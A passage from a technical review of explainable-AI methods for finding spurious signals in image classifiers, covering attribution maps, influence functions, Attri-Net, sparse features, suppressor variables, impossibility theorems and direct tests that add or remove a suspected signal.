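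Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give a tester false confidence. People usually take it as a good sign if the most influential images belong to the right class, and by that standard the spurious models looked better than the normal ones. To find the fault, the tester has to choose a test image with the signal and then notice that the top-ranked training images share it, so they conclude that she must know the signal beforehand. She could also pick such an image by luck. She might then notice the tags in a row of X-rays more easily than one bright corner in a map, but she probably wouldn't notice a slight blur in a row of backgrounds.

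She also needs the training images, which the engineer with the knee classifier may never have received. If she has them and every image in one class carries a tag, she could find the tag by looking through that class. The ranking would add some evidence that the classifier uses the tag.

### Marking pixels in the training images

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025) combines the ranking with a map of each training image, based on the image's cosine similarity score. Influence functions can give tagged images too little weight. A tag makes an image easy to classify, so $p_i - y_i$ may be only −0.01 for a tagged image and −0.4 for a difficult one, which gives the difficult image 40 times the weight. The cosine removes this difference by dividing by the length of each gradient.

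The paper illustrates the idea with a case that has an exact answer. A linear model has to learn $y = x_1 + x_2$, but all the training points except one lie on the $x_1$ axis and contain no information about $x_2$. The exception is $(0, c)$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the prediction for a test point $(0, t)$ is

$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

For $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 3$, this is 2.4. A ranking of training examples would assign all 2.4 to the single informative point, while training feature attribution assigns it all to that point's second coordinate.

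The planted-signal test used the sheep-and-cow network, whose sheep training images had a red square in the lower right corner. The network misclassified a test image of a sheep without the square as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, which looked sensible but did not reveal the cause of the error. The most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and its Grad-CAM map highlighted the square.

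Attribution maps are least useful in this situation because the tester's image doesn't contain the signal. The method avoids the problem by explaining a different image. However, the evidence is a single example, and the experimenters did not show the map from a network that ignores the square. They attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the patch being absent from the test image, but the choice of class to explain may also have mattered.

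A larger test used dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10. The experimenters put a coloured patch on a share of the dog training images and trained a new network for each of 17 shares from 0 to 100 per cent. They also pasted the patch onto test ships. As the share rose, the networks soon began to classify these ships as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it.

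For each network, they took five patched ships and the ten training images that most strongly opposed the correct label of each. They then measured what proportion of the top 10 per cent of pixels in the maps lay inside the patch. This proportion rose with the share of patched dogs. Part of the rise is automatic, because more of the training images contained a patch as the share increased, and a map can't mark a patch in an image that has none. Measuring only the patched training images would separate the two effects. The test ships also contained the patch, so this experiment doesn't repeat the most interesting feature of the sheep example.

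### A classifier that decides from its own maps

Every method so far explains a classifier after training, and the explanation may be wrong. Attri-Net, which Sun and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, is a classifier that first draws an attribution map $M(x)$ for each disease and then makes its prediction from the map with a simple logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i\, M_i(x)\Big)$$

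Here $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Any signal that affects the prediction has to pass through the map, so it leaves some trace there.

Attri-Net was about as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-50, and its results were more balanced across the three signals than those of SHAP, the best post hoc method. In the example with the thin bright lines, which SHAP handled poorly, only Attri-Net's map showed the lines in a way a person could recognise.

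The two methods also differed on images where both found the signal. SHAP tended to highlight only the signal, whereas Attri-Net also highlighted parts of the image related to an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have made their decisions differently. The comparison therefore depends on both the quality of the explanation and the behaviour of the classifier. Attri-Net uses a network to produce its maps, and nothing explains why that network makes a region bright. Attri-Net's design also can't help someone who has to check an existing classifier, and a tester with only clean X-rays would still see no tag.

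### Sparse features in vision transformers

Since 2025, researchers have also looked for spurious signals with sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that convert a classifier's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any picture. A person can name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The essay *Position* (2025) argues that this makes sparse autoencoders suitable for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, because nobody has to specify the concepts in advance, which would remove TCAV's main limitation.

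Most of the tests on vision models have used signals that the researchers already knew about. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds the relevant features by comparing average activations on training images with and without the signal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported spurious features. It found the feature in every class, but the researchers had chosen a picture that contained it.

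Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, come closest to searching for spurious features without first guessing what they might be. They use a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 6,144 features per layer and about 35 active at a time. From its weights, they compute how strongly each feature feeds into the feature for a class. They call a feature spurious if this connection is strong but the two are rarely active together in pictures of the class. The procedure found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also reported.

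These are two examples, and nobody planted the signals, so we can't tell how many the procedure missed. The rule also depends heavily on the pictures. If every picture of a class has a tag, the tag and the class are always active together, and the rule would label the tag "causal". Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining pictures from three collections. The rule might help a tester whose own images are clean, provided that the transcoder's training data contained enough tags for it to form a feature for them.

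Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a classifier's reliance on a planted background. The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water, and a classifier trained on it often mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds. The researchers switched off the features that mattered for only one of the two backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

| Features switched off | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
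|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Land concepts chosen by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Chosen with the transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The random choice made the results much worse, so the gain from 0.48 to 0.71 is good evidence that the transcoder had isolated features of the background. But the procedure began by sorting training images by background, and a tester who can do that already suspects the background. The ordinary sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, helped only slightly.

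Two further studies test whether the features correspond to recognisable concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withheld the labels of known objects during training and found that the features matched those objects better than older unsupervised methods did. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. When the list of features was longer, the features sometimes responded less faithfully to the change, so adding features doesn't necessarily make an obscure signal easier to find. Neither study tests whether a classifier relies on a concept. There still seems to be no experiment in which researchers plant a signal, keep it secret and give testers only the list of features.

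### What the tester has to supply

The methods differ mainly in what a tester must already have before they can reveal a signal.

| Method | Must she name the signal? | Must her test image contain it? | Does she need the training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | No | Usually | No |
| TCAV | Yes | No, only the concept examples | No |
| Influence functions | No | Yes, for a clear result | Yes |
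| Training feature attribution | No | Not in the sheep example | Yes |
| Attri-Net | No | Usually | Yes, to train a new classifier |
| Sparse features | No, but most tests did | Depends on the procedure | No, but a large set of similar images |

Unknown signals are therefore a difficulty for these methods as well as for attribution maps. TCAV can detect a tag without a tagged test image, but only if the tester thinks of tags. Testing every classifier against a standing list of common artefacts would catch the familiar ones, but it would still have missed the blur. Influence functions responded to the blur and don't require a guess, but the tester must still work out what a group of training images has in common.

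For the engineer with clean knee X-rays, training feature attribution looks the most promising of these methods, if she can get the training data. In the sheep example, it revealed a planted signal starting from a clean test image, without anyone naming the signal first. But that is a single example, and the people who read the map already knew where the red square was.

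## Theoretical limits of attribution maps and the alternative of testing the classifier directly

Some of the failures described so far may come from crude approximations that a better attribution method could avoid. Others would remain even if every score were computed exactly, because the scores don't measure what the tester needs to know. A tester who already suspects a particular signal can skip the map and test the classifier directly by changing that signal in the image.

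### Different faults in the same pixels

Suppose one dog-breed classifier relies on the trees behind the dog and another on how blurred the background is. Their ideal attribution maps are identical, bright on the background and dark on the dog. A tester would probably blame the trees in both cases, because she can see them. The maps in the 2022 experiments did not mark the blurred background clearly, but even if they had, a tester might never have thought of the blur.

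A method could get round this by scoring properties as well as places. *Feature salience* describes a test in which the experimenters stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation, so lightness received its own score. They then darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting classifier clearly relied on brightness, since its AUC was 0.97 on pictures altered in the same way but only 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class.

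The maps gave little sign of this. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness a larger share of the score in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, even for classifiers trained on data in which brightness did not predict the class. This is probably because several of these methods multiply by the pixel's value. If hue, lightness and saturation are all 0.5 and have equal gradients, lightness gets a third of the score, and raising lightness to 0.7 increases its share to 41 per cent, whatever the classifier has learned. The exception was Deconvolution, which gave lightness slightly more weight in altered pictures only when the classifier relied on brightness.

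### A pixel that helps without predicting the label

A second difficulty arises when a classifier has a good reason to use an irrelevant pixel. Let the label $z$ be 1 if a bone in an X-ray is dense and −1 if it is thin. The exposure $d$ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability and has nothing to do with the bone. The classifier receives the brightness of the bone and the brightness of an empty corner:

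$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The bone's brightness alone is often ambiguous. A value of 1 can mean a dense bone at normal exposure or a thin bone in an overexposed picture. The best linear classifier subtracts the corner:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

It is always right, although the corner by itself is useless for predicting the label. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how common explanation methods treat such a feature. The table shows the results of some of these methods for a dense bone in an underexposed picture, with $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = -2$ and an output of 1.

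| Method | Score of the bone | Score of the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, missing values drawn independently | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, missing values drawn to fit the known ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern (covariance of each feature with the output) | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, computed exactly as defined, assign the bone a negative score for the correct answer and assign all the positive score to the corner.

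Wilming and colleagues used a more general version with correlated Gaussian noise. In absolute value, the suppressor's weight is $cs_1/s_2$ times the informative feature's, where $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative feature, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would therefore not remove it.

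LIME also assigns importance to the suppressor. Deletion tests do too, because removing the corner leaves the classifier with only $z + d$, which causes errors. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero, including Pattern, all use the statistics of the training data as well as the classifier.

### Whether the corner's score is an error

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that such scores make a method unfit for finding faults. A tester who sees an empty corner highlighted may suspect that the classifier relies on a hospital tag and reject a sound classifier. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that, at a minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They also question whether this classifier "uses" the exposure, since a change in exposure shifts the brightness of the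 bone and the corner together and leaves the output the same.

However, the function does depend on the corner. If someone crops the picture and fills the corner with 0, the output for the dense bone changes from 1 to −1. A map that left the corner dark would not show this weakness. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither way of filling in missing values for SHAP is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data.

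The proposed requirement can also exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose each X-ray has a mark in each of two corners, and the label depends only on whether the marks match. Neither mark predicts the label on its own, so a rule that is applied to each feature separately would exclude both. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which treats the suppressor problem as a form of collider bias, makes this point with a similar example. The objection is serious for images because a single pixel seldom means much by itself.

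The score seems to be correct about the function but to support a wrong conclusion about the label. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim only to identify which features a model uses, not to explain how or why it uses them. The tester also needs to know how and why, because relying on a tag that predicts the label is a defect, whereas using a corner to correct for exposure is not.

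The same example shows that a requirement Zhou and colleagues set for attribution methods does not always hold. They reason that relying on a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border added to random pictures, can only harm performance, so the feature's share of the score should fall towards zero as the classifier improves. This is true of a border that carries no other information, but the corner in the example is also unrelated to the label, and using it makes the classifier perfect.

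*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-feature example and extends the Pattern approach to non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions improved benchmark results. However, these extensions need representative data, which someone who receives only a trained classifier may not have.

### What the scores can't determine

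A broader limit comes from Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline $x'$, or the average output over several baselines:

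$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Linearity concerns classifiers that are sums of separate functions of each pixel, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A method is linear if each pixel then gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier. Completeness determines what that score must be:

$$\phi_j(f, x) = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

With a single baseline, the score depends on the function's value at only two points. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.6 and a black baseline of 0, those points are 0.6 and 0. The next table compares three possible functions of this pixel.

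| Function | Score | Change in output if the pixel brightens by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Rises to 0.6 by a brightness of 0.3, then stays flat | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises to 0.9 by a brightness of 0.3, then falls steadily | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The tester wants to know whether the classifier responds to small changes in this pixel, and she sees a score of 0.6 in every case. Suppose her rule for reading scores leads her to answer "yes" with probability $q$. She is right about the first function with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin.

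The general proof works in the same way. It takes two classifiers that behave differently near the image and bends one of them elsewhere until both have the same scores. No rule based on the scores can then tell them apart. If sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any classifier that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any classifier that doesn't, then

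$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof assumes that the class of possible classifiers includes these bent functions, which is true of neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the tester is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several tasks, including identifying spurious features.

### What the theorem leaves open

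The theorem guarantees that a misleading pair of classifiers exists, but training may rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that attribution methods performed close to random guessing, so the problem isn't limited to functions constructed for the proof. A method that fails in the worst case can still do reasonably well on a bright tag, as Integrated Gradients did in some of the planted-signal tests.

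The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the three functions in the table, the gradient is 1, 0 and −1, which correctly describes the effect of small changes but would mislead a tester who wanted to know about a large one. The second function has a gradient of zero, but blacking out the pixel lowers the output by 0.6, so the score of 0.6 is correct for that change.

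Planted tags are large changes too, and the tester can choose a baseline to suit them. If she explains a tagged X-ray using the same X-ray without the tag as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives zero to every pixel outside the tag, and the scores inside it add up to the tag's effect on the output. This removes the ambiguity, but she could get the same total by running the classifier on both X-rays and subtracting one output from the other.

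Later work has questioned the two properties themselves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, add a third common requirement, that a feature the function never depends on must score zero. They prove that any method meeting all three gives

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $x_0$ is any reference point and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If small changes in the function can cause only limited changes in the scores, the remainder is at most $L_x d M / 2$. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ measures how sharply the function curves, and $L_x$ how strongly the scores react to changes in the function. For a nearly linear classifier, all such methods therefore give nearly the same answer. The bound is very loose for photographs. With 150,528 inputs and $L_x = 1$, the curvature would have to be below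 about 0.000013 to keep the remainder under 1.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity and building the scores from very simple functions. The theorem requires completeness, so it doesn't apply to their method, but the suppressor problem may still arise. One version of the method scores a feature by averaging the output over all values of the other features. For $x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between 0 and 1, this gives $x_2$ a score of $0.5 - x_2$.

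*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change what it computes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that the method works, since the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that returned random scores either.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If birds always appear against sky, one network may rely more on the bird and another, equally accurate, more on the sky. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two, so it can't be stable. This matters to a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the data from one network's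 map, but a tester deciding whether to approve one classifier can give up stability and ask only for faithfulness.

Guarantees are easiest to obtain for simple classifiers, such as sums of separate functions, which a person could inspect without an attribution map. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) compares this to clustering, where guarantees required assumptions so strong that the clusters would have been obvious anyway.

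### Adding or removing the signal

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the classifier repeatedly. For a suspected tag, the tester can take $n$ images, make a version of each with and without the tag, and average the change in the probability $p_c$ of the class in question:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_c(x_i \text{ with tag}) - p_c(x_i \text{ without tag})\big]$$

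The spurious score is a version of this test that counts changed predictions. It measures the behaviour she cares about, without needing a baseline or a theory of how to assign credit to features. It also works when the planted defect is a blur.

She should include a control, because any unfamiliar object can change a classifier's output. If the tag raises the probability of pre-puberty by 0.60 on average and a blank rectangle of the same size raises it by 0.05, the tag's content probably matters. If the rectangle raises it by 0.55, most of the effect comes from pasting in a rectangle.

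The watermark experiment in *Feature salience* compares direct testing with maps. The experimenters used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, divided into training and test sets, and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained classifiers on each version and tested every classifier on all three. The table gives the AUC.

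| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifiers in the first row use the shortcut, since they do best when the watermark goes with dogs and drop by 13 points when it no longer does. The maps hardly distinguished these classifiers from those in the second row. In watermarked pictures, the watermark's area scored about twice the picture's average for classifiers of all three kinds. Which of these two rows a classifier came from explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in that score.

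This is strong evidence that a bright watermark in a map doesn't prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut, but some of the bright maps may have been correct. Watermarks did affect the classifiers in the third row, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. The classifiers in the second row may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it, which would make the watermark a suppressor. The experimenters also took absolute values before comparing the maps, which removed the signs of the scores. Those signs might have shown whether the watermark counted as evidence for "dog", as it should in a classifier that relies on the shortcut.

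### What a map adds to a direct test

Once the tester has named a signal and can edit it, an attribution map adds little. It may still show which part of a tag matters, or help when a realistic edit is difficult. Removing an object, for example, requires filling in what was behind it, and the filled-in patch may itself affect the prediction. Some signals, such as the traces of a patient's sex in a brain scan, are hard to edit at all.

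The best argument for maps is that they suggest what to test. Direct testing can't easily replace them for this purpose, because an image can be changed in too many ways. Dividing an image into only ten regions and blanking out every combination of them gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions to run, and blanking is only one kind of change. The researchers who found the dark edge in the leopard pictures used a map first and then ran a direct test.

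Many false alarms are tolerable when maps are used this way. If a tester forms ten suspicions from ten bright regions and only one is right, testing each on 200 pairs of images takes 4,000 runs, which usually means a few minutes. She would lose much more by treating each bright region as a finding. A signal that the maps miss is a worse problem, since it never gets onto her list of suspicions. Maps are therefore a poor guide to faults like blur, and a clean-looking map is no reason to stop searching. The traces that Cardozo and colleagues detected in maps of clean images don't help here either, unless a person can work out from them what to edit.

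### Published advice

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues explained how to confirm that a classifier relies on a suspected visible signal. They recommended computing attribution maps for the class associated with the signal, on images that contain it. To use concept scores, a practitioner must know the concept in advance and test it against that same class. To rank training examples, she should use a test image that contains the signal.

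Anyone who can follow this guidance can also test the classifier directly, because they already have a named signal, images that contain it and the class it points to. They may still want the map as additional evidence. But the same study found that maps often mark a tag the classifier ignores, so if the map and the direct test disagree, the change in prediction deserves more weight.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to train other classifiers that are guaranteed to use certain known features, and to do a "dry run" of the explanation method on them before examining the real classifier. This advice also applies when the signal is unknown. The engineer with the knee X-rays could randomise the labels of some similar images, blur the backgrounds of one class and train a classifier on the result. If the method's maps for this classifier don't show the blur, she knows not to rely on the method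 for blur.

This advice doesn't mention that the dry run should include a classifier that ignores the planted feature. Otherwise a method that marks every tag, as Guided Backpropagation tends to, would pass. The dry run should also cover several kinds of signal, because success with a tag is little evidence that a method can detect thin lines or a change in brightness.
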